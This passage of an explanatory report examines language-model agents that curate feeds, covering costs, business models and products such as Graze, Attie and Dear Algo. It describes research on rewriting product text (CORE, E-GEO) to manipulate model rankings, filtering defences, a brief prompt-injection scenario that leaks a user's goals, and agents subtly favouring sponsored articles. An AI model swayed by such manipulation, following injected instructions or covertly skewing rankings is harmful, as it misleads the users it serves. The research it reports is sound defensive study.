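| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the text | 82.5% | 1.3 | 2.5% | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the text | 2.6% | 5.6 | 44.9% | 1.9 |

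Tuning moved the product up by about three places or more on every model in the table except Claude, which ranked the CORE version last on average. The gain was smaller on three models outside the table, and only 1.5 places on one of them. Kong and colleagues don't explain why Claude differed. It ranked the version tuned by another method, E-GEO, almost as highly as the original, so it didn't reject all tuned text.

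The experiment probably exaggerates what a publisher could gain. The six products differed almost only in their text, so the ranking had to depend on it, whereas two articles on flood policy usually differ in substance. The optimisers could also rewrite customers' reviews, which an honest seller can't do. And the researchers gave the models links to the pages, so the test doesn't show whether tuning makes a page easier to find.

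*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured smaller gains among products and documents that really differed. It tested 15 methods on 729 items, using four small models from 2024. On the main test model, the best attack, which could repeatedly query the ranker, raised an item by the equivalent of 1.6 places in a list of ten. A general rewrite made without querying the ranker gained 1.1 places and moved 22% of items into first place. These figures also depend heavily on the test's design. One method's average gain fell to a fifth of its original size when Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts with their own procedure instead of the one used by the method's inventors.

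Defences had mixed results. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model to identify text meant to influence a ranking. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of untouched descriptions, it caught only 31% of the general rewrites, which kept most of their ranking gain. Filtering with a list of promotional phrases removed nearly all of that gain but caught only 19% of rewrites that added statistics. When both filters were used, no rewriting style gained more than about 0.4 places, but the filters flagged a tenth of the untouched descriptions. Readers might be more willing to lose a tenth of legitimate listings when choosing a garden hose than a tenth of legitimate posts when choosing blogs to read.

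Fact-checking can catch invented numbers, but it did not stop CORE. In Kong's study, a program compared the numbers in each description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions written by a method that adds statistics, many of them invented, but only one written by CORE. When the researchers moved the flagged products to the bottom, CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT rose from 82.5% to 86.3% because it had lost a competitor.

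### Errors without an attacker

A model's choice can change even when nobody has altered the text. Kong and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rank the same products twice, listing them in the same order each time. They also tested several models with the order reversed. The table shows how often the same product came first in both rankings when all prices were equal.

| Model | What changed | Same product first |
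|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | Nothing | 80.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | Order reversed | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Order reversed | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Order reversed | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Order reversed | 43.6% |

ChatGPT changed its first choice for a fifth of the brands even when the list was repeated in the same order, and reversing the order made it only slightly less consistent. Order still had a systematic effect. The CORE version was the first choice 93.8% of the time when it was listed first and 73.8% when it was listed last. The other models were not tested with a plain repeat, so some of their inconsistency may also be due to chance.

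Claude's low figure is less serious than it looks, because its two complete rankings were very similar and its choice mostly switched between the original and the E-GEO version, which it rated almost equally. Order probably matters most when options are this close, as they often are in feeds, where dozens of posts may suit a reader about equally well. An agent can shuffle the posts, rank them several times and combine the results, as Nimase and colleagues did with ten orders, but ten rankings cost about ten times as much as one.

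Models' choices also depend on where an item comes from. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports tests of 12 agent models on choices such as which hotel to book or which paper to cite. Each model preferred some websites and services to others, and these preferences were largely the same across models. In some tests, one of two items met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. When the sources were swapped, they almost never chose it.

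This could be a serious problem for a startup that curates blogs, since its purpose is to find good, little-known writers. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and so did supplying missing information or a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions. But a source's name is sometimes good evidence. A reader who wants reliable medical news would want the agent to check whether an article came from a hospital or a supplement shop. One compromise is to judge relevance and writing with the name hidden, then check reliability separately.

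A model's preference for certain outlets can give a feed a political slant. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose one of three articles about the same event, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed the balance of the models' choices. Smaller models tended to have weaker preferences. A user who asks only for "good reporting" therefore leaves part of the feed's political balance to the model's preferences among outlets, and is unlikely to notice from one day's feed.

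In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that models such as GPT-4 chose products, papers and films with machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did. If current models do the same, a blogger who writes without AI help would be at a disadvantage. The live-web test can't show whether they do, because it included no text by human authors.

### Does an obedient agent narrow the feed?

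An agent can reasonably narrow a feed's topics when a user asks for less football and more housing policy. But it might also leave out things the user never considered excluding, such as a good argument against their favourite housing policy. Some users may ask outright for one side of politics, but an agent could narrow the feed even for those who didn't.

Lazar and colleagues think the fear of "filter bubbles", in which personalisation hides whatever a person doesn't already agree with, is likely to remain exaggerated. They point out that people can already avoid opposing views but mostly don't, and that a user can ask an agent for variety in plain language. The first point is weaker than it looks, because avoiding opposing views now takes continual effort, as friends and ranking software keep bringing them back. An agent could filter them out every day after a one-sentence request.

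Most research on filter bubbles concerns feeds that take no instructions from their users. Eytan Bakshy and colleagues reported in 2015 that Facebook's ranking slightly reduced the news people saw from the other political side, and that people's choice of friends reduced it more. In a 2020 experiment, showing Facebook users less content from like-minded sources didn't change their political attitudes. These findings give some reason to doubt that a narrower feed would make people more extreme, but we can't tell from them how narrow a feed becomes when an agent follows a user's written request.

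There is much less evidence about language models. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma and colleagues asked people to research contested issues. People who used a conversational search tool built on a language model asked more one-sided questions than those who used ordinary web search, and even more so when the tool shared their opinion. The models in the study are now old, and a short search session differs from months of using a feed. The Twitter audit found narrowing in a feed ranked by stated preferences, but no language model chose the tweets. A better test would give people agents for several months and track the range of subjects, sources and viewpoints they saw.

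Designers needn't wait for that test to add variety. Bonsai lets some neutral posts through, and one of the blog readers described earlier chooses a fifth of its articles at random. Random articles widen the range of subjects but may not include the strongest arguments against the user's views, so an agent would have to look for those deliberately. Lazar and colleagues suggest that rules could forbid the worst designs, but someone would then have to decide how much variety adults must accept.

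### Many agents built on a few models

People manipulate engagement ranking too. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published an internal Facebook report from 2019, which found that troll-farm pages were reaching about 140 million Americans a month. Three-quarters of those people had never followed any of the pages. Facebook's system had shown them the posts because the posts drew reactions.

Manipulating a curation agent may take only a page of text, without the real or convincingly faked reactions needed to manipulate an engagement-optimised feed. An article that nobody has enjoyed could therefore score well. But an agent can reject a provocative post no matter how many replies it gets, which is hard for a ranker that rewards replies. Combining the model's ratings with readers' reactions would make manipulation harder. If readers keep voting down articles that the model rates highly, that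 is evidence that the model overrates their style, though readers will miss falsehoods they like.

Lazar and colleagues hope that central control over attention would weaken if everyone had their own agent. Different agents should also offer some protection against manipulation, because a publisher can't see each user's instructions and would find it hard to guarantee first place with every reader. In Nimase's tests, text optimised using a ranker's internal workings gained almost nothing when the ranking prompt was unfamiliar. Kong and colleagues found that any two of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok chose the same product for only 49% to 66% of brands.

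But a publisher doesn't need every reader, and persuasive writing works on many models. In Nimase's study, the methods that worked best on one language model tended to work best on the other three, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. CORE was tuned on OpenAI's models, yet it also won on Gemini and Grok. A million agents with different instructions could therefore share one weakness if they all use the same few models. Models also share source preferences, so an outlet that one model undervalues may gain little when readers switch to another.

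Combining models that disagree would help somewhat. Averaging the ranks ChatGPT and Claude gave in Kong's test leaves the CORE version and the original almost level, which removes one exploit. But it puts the E-GEO version first, so a publisher could still win by finding text that both models rank highly.

Manipulation would also be harder to police with personal agents. When a platform discovers a trick, it can protect all its users by changing one algorithm. Its staff can also see the same post spreading through millions of feeds, whereas a private agent has access only to its own user's feed. Lazar and colleagues accept that decentralisation makes policing more difficult. Agents could share reports of suspected manipulation without revealing what their users read, much as email services share lists of known spammers, but someone would have to run that system and guard it against false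 reports.

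## Costs, revenue and whose interests the agent serves

Ranking a list several times and combining the results makes an agent more reliable, but somebody has to pay for every reading. Neither lsusr nor Lazar and colleagues said how much language-model curation would cost. At late 2026 prices, a small model can do one person's reading for a few dollars a month, while one of the best models would cost hundreds.

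### The cost of one person's feed

Companies that host language models charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more per token for the text a model generates (output) than for the text it is given (input).

Consider two users. One wants the best of 300 new blog articles a day. The other wants the best of 10,000 short posts a day, which is how many Popowski and colleagues usually checked to build a single feed. The estimate assumes that:

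- an article has 1,500 words (2,000 tokens) and a post has 45 words (60 tokens);
- the user's goals and the scoring rules take up 500 tokens, roughly the length of the news specification that came out of Popowski's interview;
- the model reads articles one at a time and posts in groups of 50, and sees the instructions once each time;
- it writes 10 tokens per item, enough for a label and a score, with no reasoning;
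- all models split text into the same number of tokens, a month has 30 days, and the company pays standard list prices;
- content, servers and staff cost nothing.

The small model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). For the first user, Luna reads 300 × 2,500 = 750,000 tokens a day, which costs 7.5 cents, and writes 3,000 tokens, which costs 0.15 cents. The total is 7.65 cents a day, or $2.30 a month.

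The other prices come from Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 300 articles a day | 10,000 posts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2.30 a month | $3.60 a month |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $46 a month | $72 a month |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $184 a month | $288 a month |

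Both users' daily reading totals 600,000 tokens, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the instructions and the replies. Small design choices can change these figures a lot. If Luna read the posts one at a time, it would process the same instructions 10,000 times a day, and the monthly cost would rise from $3.60 to $18.30. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning about each post would add another $30 a month with Luna, or $2,400 with Astra.

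Comparing articles in pairs, as the blog-ranking system described earlier does, is also expensive. Luna would cost about $33 a month instead of $2.30 if it made eight comparisons per new article and read both articles in full each time.

Finding articles can cost more than reading them. OpenAI charges $10 for every thousand web searches, plus the tokens in the results. An agent that ran 100 searches a day would spend $30 a month on search fees, before token and scoring costs. A charge of one cent per page, like the one considered earlier for publishers, would add $90 a month for 300 articles a day. Video costs more because the agent needs a transcript. At OpenAI's cheapest listed rate of $0.003 a minute, transcribing 300 one-minute videos a day costs about $27 a month.

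Model prices have been falling fast. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, records that on 30 July 2026 the company cut the input price of Luna's predecessor from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens. In September, Luna's input price was half that. Reading 300 articles a day with OpenAI's small model therefore cost $23 a month in July and a tenth of that in September. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists an older small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at ten times Luna's price. List prices are what customers pay, which may be more or less than it costs to run the model. A startup that depends on one supplier has no guarantee that its prices will stay low.

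### Filters, small models and shared scores

An agent can cut costs by using its best model on only some of the items. An embedding search can first discard the obviously irrelevant ones, at $0.02 per million tokens according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. A small model can also do the first reading and pass the items it ranks highest to a large one. The table assumes that embeddings remove 80% of the articles or 95% of the posts, and that in the last row Astra rereads the 30 articles or 200 posts that Luna ranks highest.

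| Method | 300 articles a day | 10,000 posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Luna reads everything | $2.30 a month | $3.60 a month |
| Embeddings, then Luna | $0.82 a month | $0.54 a month |
| Astra reads everything | $184 a month | $288 a month |
| Embeddings, then Astra | $37 a month | $15 a month |
| Luna, then Astra | $21 a month | $9 a month |

The table shows these savings but not the good articles that embeddings, a crude filter, will throw away. Using Luna for the first reading costs more than using embeddings but would probably lose fewer good articles. With short posts, Luna also leaves so few for Astra to read that the total cost is lower than with the embedding filter.

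Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one's judgements, could cut costs further. Carroll and colleagues did this for films. Popowski and colleagues suggest something similar, a small model trained on a user's preferences, because GPT-5 took several minutes to rate the posts for one feed, which is too slow for someone waiting on an app. A startup would probably have to train an open model, because OpenAI is closing its service for customising models and no longer accepts new users.

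The biggest savings come from sharing computation across users. An article's embedding is the same for every reader, so a company needs to compute it only once. Scores are harder to share because they depend on each user's goals. A company could instead have a model rate each article on a fixed list of qualities, such as subject, tone and technical depth, and combine those ratings differently for each person. If Luna rated 100,000 articles a day, reading 2,500 tokens and writing 200 for each, the bill would be $35 a day, or $1,050 a month. Split among 10,000 users, that is about ten cents each per month.

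However, a fixed list can't cover every request. It might include "technical depth" but not "written by someone who has actually worked on a fishing boat". A sensible system would use shared ratings to make a shortlist, then check the shortlist against the user's own words. Users with the same request can share all of the scoring, so a custom feed with 10,000 readers costs no more to score than a feed with one.

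### What a platform earns from each user

Meta earned $63.06 billion in advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and an average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is about $17.30 per daily user for the quarter, or $5.80 a month, and Luna could do either user's reading for less than that monthly amount.

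For a company deciding whether to adopt such a feed, operating profit is a better comparison than revenue, because Meta already spends most of its revenue. Excluding a large legal charge, its operating profit was about $2.10 per daily user per month. At list prices, having Luna read 300 articles a day for every user would use up all of that profit. Filtered and shared scoring would use much less, and Meta wouldn't pay list prices because it has its own frontier model, announced in the same quarter (Meta, 2026). So lsusr was right that running costs discourage the platforms, but those costs now look fairly modest beside the revenue the platforms might lose if people scrolled less.

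Revenue per user also varies widely by region. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta reported about $68 per monthly Facebook user in the United States and Canada, against $13 worldwide. Meta therefore loses far more revenue when an American spends less time on Facebook than when the average user does, and Americans are among the people most likely to pay for an alternative.

Kagi, a search engine without advertisements, has charged $10 a month for unlimited searches. Meta cut the price of ad-free Facebook or Instagram in the European Union to €5.99 a month in late 2024. Suppose a blog curator charges $10 a month and an app store keeps 15%. After Luna's $2.30, the company has $6.20 a month left from each subscriber. It would need about 27,000 subscribers to cover ten employees costing $200,000 a year each, and that would leave nothing for searches, servers or publishers' fees.

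That is a small number beside YouTube's audience, and a business of this size looks feasible. The difficulty is supporting free users. If 3% of users pay, each subscriber has to cover about 32 others. At $2.30 each, they would cost $74 a month, far more than the subscriber brings in. Shared scoring, at ten cents each, would reduce this to about $3. A company that wants individual scoring and a large free audience will therefore need another source of income, most obviously advertising.

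### What happened to earlier curators

The best-known attempt failed for lack of demand. Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, launched the news app Artifact in early 2023. It used language models to summarise articles and rewrite clickbait headlines, but it learned from what people read, so it wasn't a curation agent in the sense used here. In January 2024 Systrom announced that it would close, writing that a core group of users loved it but the market was too small to justify further investment. The app immediately stopped accepting new comments and posts because moderating them took too much work.

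Yahoo bought Artifact's technology that April, after the startup had failed to find an audience, and put it into its own news app. lsusr had instead expected incumbents to copy a successful startup.

Artifact had famous founders and enough money, and Systrom didn't blame the quality of its recommendations. Prismatic, an earlier news recommender, gave a similar explanation when it closed its app in 2015, saying that distributing other people's articles was a hard business and that it hadn't grown fast enough. Nuzzel, which gathered links shared by a person's Twitter contacts, shut down in 2021 after Twitter bought its parent company.

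None of these products could follow a request like "housing policy, but not football", so their failure doesn't show that nobody wants one that can. It does count against the idea that readers are eager for better article recommendations. Systrom's judgement also depended on what he hoped for, since a market too small for venture investors could still support ten people.

However, the most commercially successful independent news recommender, Toutiao, ranked stories by users' predicted behaviour and sold advertisements. ByteDance launched it in China in 2012, and within about five years it had more than 100 million daily users. ByteDance later applied the same approach to short video with TikTok.

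Subscriptions have worked on a smaller scale. Kagi passed 50,000 paying members in 2025, which at $10 a month would bring in at most about $6 million a year. The calculation above describes roughly this kind of business, though people may value a search engine more than a reading list. Substack passed five million paid subscriptions in March 2025, but its customers pay for particular writers, and a curator has to persuade readers to pay again for help choosing among them.

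### How funding affects the ranking

A curation agent built with good intentions can still drift towards what earns its owner money. An owner that sells advertisements earns more when users come back often and stay longer, the same conflict of interest that lsusr attributes to the platforms. Commissions on readers' purchases instead give the owner a reason to have the agent rank a favourable camera review with shopping links above a better one that recommends keeping the old camera. The agent wouldn't need to misrepresent either article. A small boost to the first review's score when the two are close would be enough, and the user would have no easy way to detect it.

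Subscriptions fit the user's interests better, but not perfectly. The company keeps its income as long as the customer doesn't cancel, and every article the model reads costs money, so the company could save by quietly switching to a cheaper model or searching fewer sources. It might not lose many customers by doing this, because users can't tell which articles they weren't shown.

Search engines have already faced this conflict of interest. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in 1998 that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers and away from the needs of users. Google later built one of the largest advertising businesses in the world.

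Companies that make AI assistants now face the same choice. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not sell users' conversations to advertisers. The same month, Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising. It argued that even advertisements that didn't influence the answers would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with the assistant. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument, since its revenue comes mostly from subscriptions and business customers, but the argument applies directly to curation. A list of ten articles also has no clear separate place for advertisements, like the space below an assistant's answer, so a sponsored article would compete with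 the real recommendations for the reader's attention.

Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see across its apps in most countries, though it says it won't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements. Someone who tells the assistant they've become interested in hiking may then see advertisements for boots. Meta uses the same information to improve both the feed and the advertising, and users can't easily accept one without the other.

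Legal claims can also put pressure on platforms. Meta's third-quarter profit fell mostly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with American states over social media and teenagers' mental health. The charge equalled about 16% of the quarter's advertising revenue. Regular settlements of this kind would make heavy use less profitable, but a single one leaves most of the incentive to encourage heavy use in place.

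### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) describes these conflicts by comparing kinds of intermediary. A lawyer represents one side, while a matchmaker mediates between two and may serve either of them or only their own interests. Intermediaries also differ in how much they control what the two sides can do. A platform such as Facebook mediates between users and advertisers for its own benefit and sets nearly all the terms on which they interact.

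A platform agent is a language-model agent that a company controls and runs in its own interests. An agent advocate acts only in its user's interests. Kapoor and colleagues treat these as two ends of a scale, so a subscription service that also takes commissions would fall somewhere between them.

They expect the big platforms to supply these agents by default, because they already have the users, the data and expensive models that need to earn a return. They also expect such agents to be worse than today's feeds in some respects. Ordinary targeting relies on statistical patterns across millions of people and has little effect on most individuals. An agent that has talked to someone for years could influence that person much more precisely. If it also summarises the news, it controls the wording as well as the selection. The more it learns about someone, the harder it is for them to switch,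 because a rival would have to start from nothing.

Kapoor and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. They want governments to support capable open models and affordable computing power, so that advocates don't depend on companies they compete with. They also want technical standards. Credentials would identify an agent and who is responsible for it, and might certify that it owes its user a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the user's interests first. Shared protocols would let agents from different companies communicate, and independent clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and manipulation. Lastly, competition regulators could stop platforms from blocking agents, perhaps require platforms to supply data to authorised agents, and make sure users can move their data between agents.

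One of the paper's smaller ideas would help with publishers' fees. An advocate could read an article, decide whether it is worth its price to the user, and provably delete it if not. Publishers could then charge for the ten articles a person reads instead of the 300 the agent considers. They would have to trust the proof of deletion, and would earn nothing from the other 290.

Kapoor and colleagues themselves raise the most awkward objection, that a company building an advocate faces the same temptations as any other and may change course once it has users. They reply that their proposed interventions would improve the conditions for advocates. This is only partly convincing, because open models and access rules make it easier to start an honest company but don't stop it from changing later. The fiduciary credential addresses the problem most directly, although someone would have to audit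 rankings to enforce it.

The right to take one's data elsewhere may protect users more than the paper's brief treatment suggests. A written preference such as "long essays on economic history, nothing about celebrity lawsuits" works in any agent, whereas a taste inferred from ten years of clicks is of little use outside the system that inferred it. If users can export their written goals, votes and corrections, they could quickly leave a curator that starts favouring sponsors. They would first have to notice the favouritism, so it matters that the agent can show what it rejected as well as what it chose.

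### Keeping stated goals private

Written goals make an agent easy to leave, but they also make its records more revealing. A platform may guess from someone's clicks that they are pregnant or looking for another job. A curation agent may have such information in the person's own words, as in "no baby pictures for a while, I've just had a miscarriage" or "articles on leaving a violent husband". What people want to avoid can be as sensitive as what they want to see, and asking them in an interview how they want to feel will draw out reasons that clicks could not show. A thief, an employer or a court could therefore learn a great deal from one short file.

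An agent that uses a hosted model normally sends those goals to another company every time it scores something. The curator's promises aren't enough to protect readers' privacy, because that company has its own rules. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. Unless it qualified for an exception, a startup using Fable couldn't tell its readers that nobody stores their requests.

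A local model runs on the user's own device, so the user's goals never have to leave it. Kapoor and colleagues thought in 2025 that running capable advocates locally would remain infeasible for some time, and suggested an encrypted private cloud as another option. But they had in mind agents that could handle most of a person's business online, and scoring articles is much easier. If a small model on a good laptop reads 500 tokens a second and writes 30, it would score the 300 articles in under half an hour and the 10,000 posts in about 80 minutes, and either job could run overnight.

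| | Hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the goals | The curator and usually its model supplier | Only the user, if the software sends nothing out |
| Cost | From under a dollar to hundreds of dollars a month | A suitable device and a little electricity |
| Quality | The best models available | Small models, which may need training for the task |
| Speed | Can score many items at once | Slow, and may drain a phone's battery |
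| Updates and defences | The company can fix every user's agent at once | Depends on the user installing them |

The quality gap between small and large models may be narrower than it looks, since a small model that Xia and colleagues trained to recommend games beat a much larger one. But prompt injection also threatens privacy. If a local model can open links, a hidden instruction could make it send the user's goals to a stranger.

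Shared scoring could combine the two. A company could rate every public article on its own servers without knowing anything about its readers, then send the full set of ratings to each device, where a local model would apply the reader's private goals. Fifty one-byte ratings for each of 100,000 articles would take about 5 megabytes a day. The company would spend very little per user and would have no file of goals to lose or sell. It would also have less to offer advertisers, so a company that needs to fund a free service for a large audience may not build this system.

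## Products that let people tell a feed what to show

lsusr expected startups to build the first successful curation agents and the large platforms to copy them. By the time that forecast appeared in April 2026, Meta had already given some users of Instagram and Threads ways to tell their feeds what to show, and YouTube had tested one. The table compares these controls with three independent or open-network products.

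| Product and owner | What the user can say | How long it lasts | Effect on the engagement-optimised feed | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graze, a startup that Flipboard bought in August 2026 | Rules, set in a visual editor | Until the feed's builder changes them | Supplies a separate feed | 13 million people since late 2024 |
| Paper Skygest, run by academics | Nothing beyond choosing the feed | While the user keeps the feed | Supplies a separate feed | Over 1,000 people a day |
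| Attie, run by Bluesky | A description in ordinary language | Until the user changes the feed | Supplies a separate feed | No figure |
| Dear Algo, on Meta's Threads | A request for more or less of something | Three days at launch | Adjusts it | No total |
| Your Algorithm, on Meta's Instagram | Topics to see more or less often | Apparently until the user edits the list | Adjusts it | No figure |
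| Your custom feed, on YouTube | A description in ordinary language | Until 30 days pass without use | Adds a second feed beside it | No figure |

### Feeds that outsiders build on Bluesky

Graze lets people design Bluesky feeds without writing code. Graze's *Better, Together* (2026) reports that the company sent more than 41 billion posts to 12 million people in 21 months. By November, its home page, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, listed 49 billion posts and 13 million users across 6,500 feeds. That is about 2,000 users per feed, so nearly all of them were reading a feed that someone else had designed.

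Thirteen million is over a quarter of Bluesky's registered accounts, but it is a running total, and someone who opened one feed once probably counts the same as a daily reader. Average use is also modest, at about 3,400 posts per person over up to 21 months (41 billion posts among 12 million people). That is roughly a hundred loads of the 35 posts that X shows at a time.

Graze reached this audience with very little money. It had raised $1 million and had two staff when Flipboard, a news-reading app founded in 2010, bought it, according to The Next Web's *Flipboard acquires Graze, the tool for building your own social algorithm* (2026). Its co-founder Devin Gaffney wrote that a small team had been doing half a dozen jobs it hadn't expected to need. Graze sells sponsorships in feeds and shares the income with the people who run them. The operator of a feed of verified news says this income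 has paid for more than $500 in donations to Bluesky developers, which is little evidence of whether anyone could make a living this way.

Graze is only partly a test of curation agents, because its feeds follow their builders' rules and readers choose from the feeds available. Paper Skygest requires even less of its users, who can choose it with one tap. It collects posts about academic papers from the accounts a person already follows, and its developers, Sophie Greenwood and Nikhil Garg, have reported more than 50,000 uses a week. People who choose a feed with such a narrow purpose are still declaring a preference.

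Another popular feed works much more like the platforms' own. A developer called spacecowboy runs a "For You" feed that finds people who liked the same posts as the user and recommends what else they liked. Willison (2026) notes in *18 posts tagged “bluesky”* that about 72,000 people use it, and that a gaming computer in spacecowboy's living room serves all of them. These people could have picked a feed with a stated subject but chose one that learns from their behaviour. They may simply want a recommender without a large company behind it. Likes are also a more deliberate signal than watch time, so this feed may avoid some of the faults of an engagement-optimised one.

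### Attie

Attie comes closest to the product lsusr had in mind, although a social network company built it. Bluesky announced it in March 2026 as a separate app in which users describe the posts they want and an agent builds the feed. One sample request, quoted in The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control*, is "Builders working on agent infrastructure and open protocol design." Attie runs on Anthropic's Claude. Jay Graber, who had just stepped down as Bluesky's chief executive, led the work. In the launch post, Graber accused the major platforms of using AI to keep people on their services for longer.

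Many Bluesky users were hostile to Attie. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, collected replies to Graber's announcement, including one from a user asking how to block Attie. Within days, 125,000 accounts had blocked Attie's profile and only 1,500 followed it, according to a Mashable report in beSpacific's *Bluesky’s new AI is being rejected by users*. Only Vice President JD Vance's account had more blocks.

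The blocks are a poor measure of what people thought of the product. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) notes that Bluesky users can subscribe to shared block lists, whose maintainers can add an account for every subscriber at once. Attie soon appeared on lists with names like "AI Slop Blocklist". The product was open only to conference attendees and people from a waiting list, so almost none of those who blocked it had tried it. The article doesn't count how many blocks came from lists, and Vance's account may have gained some blocks the same way. Even 142,000 blocks amount to about 0.3% of the 43 million accounts Bluesky then had. Still, subscribing to a list that blocks AI accounts is a fairly clear sign of disliking AI. This is awkward for curation agents, because the network where they have the best technical access also has unusually many users who don't want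 them.

Bluesky has since extended Attie beyond feeds. In July it added Quests, a research mode that answers questions such as which subjects are spreading or who is influential in a field. Attie was still free and had a waiting list, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). In October it gained tools for making small websites, games, quizzes and polls. 24matins' *Attie : l’outil de Bluesky s’ouvre à la création de jeux* (2026) connects this to Bluesky's wish to revive activity on a network that had grown to 47 million registered accounts. Both articles give the size of the network but not the number of people using Attie. Bluesky would probably have concentrated on feeds if the feed builder had proved very popular, but it had always described Attie as an experiment, and Graber had hoped from the start that people would build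 whole apps with it.

Two developers who support Bluesky's open protocol give mixed reports on Attie. *On Attie, atproto, and AI* (dame.is), by one of the first people to try it, concludes that after seven months neither the best hopes nor the worst fears have come true, including the fear that Bluesky would wipe out independent builders by copying them. *thoughts on attie* (half baked, 2026), by a developer who works on AI tools for programmers, is harsher. It finds Attie's interface full of faults and argues that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, with a connector to Bluesky's data, could do everything Attie does, and do it better. Setting this up would be easier for that developer than for most people, and somebody would still have to run a server to supply the feed. Still, the argument suggests that a company selling only feed-building would have little protection against competition from the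 makers of general assistants.

Something like lsusr's sequence has therefore happened on a small scale. Graze began in late 2024, and Bluesky released its own feed builder, Attie, about sixteen months later. Bluesky didn't put Attie's method into its main feed, but Graze still became part of a larger company.

### Requests on Threads

Meta launched Dear Algo on Threads in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand on 11 February 2026. A user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, such as podcasts. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, the request adjusts the user's feed for three days, and others can apply the same request to their own feeds by reposting it.

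A request that lasts three days suits someone following a basketball tournament or avoiding spoilers for a television series they haven't finished. Someone who always wants less politics would have to post the request about 120 times a year. The reviewer in Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me* liked the feature but wanted to choose how long a request would last. The study of Dear Algo by Wang and colleagues describes a seven-day limit, so Meta has apparently used more than one version.

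The public format also discourages some of the requests that matter most, because people won't readily tell their followers that they want no baby pictures after a miscarriage, or fewer posts by a particular friend. Wang and colleagues studied people who had made private requests, which suggests that Meta recognised the problem. One advantage of the public format is that people who can't think what to ask for can see and copy others' requests.

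### Topics on Instagram

Instagram's Your Algorithm gives people a list of topics that seem to interest them, based on what they have watched and tapped, and lets them add or remove topics. Editing a list is easier than starting with an empty text box. It also lets people see some of what the system has inferred about them, which Lazar and colleagues complained that ordinary feeds seldom allow.

Instagram first tested the feature on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025, brought it to the Explore page in April 2026, and then extended it to the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. A list of topics is a crude way to state a goal, because a user can ask for more housing and less football but can't ask for calm reporting on housing from people who have worked in it. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, says users will later be able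 to choose "moods, vibes, or content types", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*.

Instagram says the topics a user chooses influence how it ranks future videos, according to The Keyword's *Instagram expands Reels algorithm controls to all English-speaking users*. Adding a topic doesn't replace engagement ranking, though. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, still describes a system that fetches photos and videos based on the user's engagement history and then ranks them. The chosen topics resemble the extra scoring term that Carroll and colleagues proposed, and Instagram decides how much they count.

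Meta's software follows some older controls more strictly than it follows requests made through Dear Algo or Your Algorithm. Meta's *User Control*, from March 2026, lists a dozen ways to shape a feed, including a list of hidden words. A vegetarian who adds "steak" no longer gets suggested posts with that word in a caption or hashtag, even if the system predicts they would enjoy them. The filter matches only words, so it misses a photograph of a steak captioned "dinner" and hides a post about a steak knife, but it always hides the posts it matches. Dear Algo and Your Algorithm can act on a much wider range of requests, but Meta decides how far to follow them. This trade-off is not technically necessary, because a language model could recognise steak in any wording and remove the post every time, much as Bonsai drops anything marked "never show".

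### A second feed on YouTube

lsusr's example was a user who tells YouTube to stop offering videos about Donald Trump. YouTube was already working on something similar. In late 2025 it ran an experiment in which people could "update your existing Home feed recommendations by entering a simple prompt", in the words of its notice as quoted in Tubefilter's *More AI*. On 27 May 2026, five or six weeks after lsusr's post, the company began to offer a custom feed to all users in the United States, as Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026) reported.

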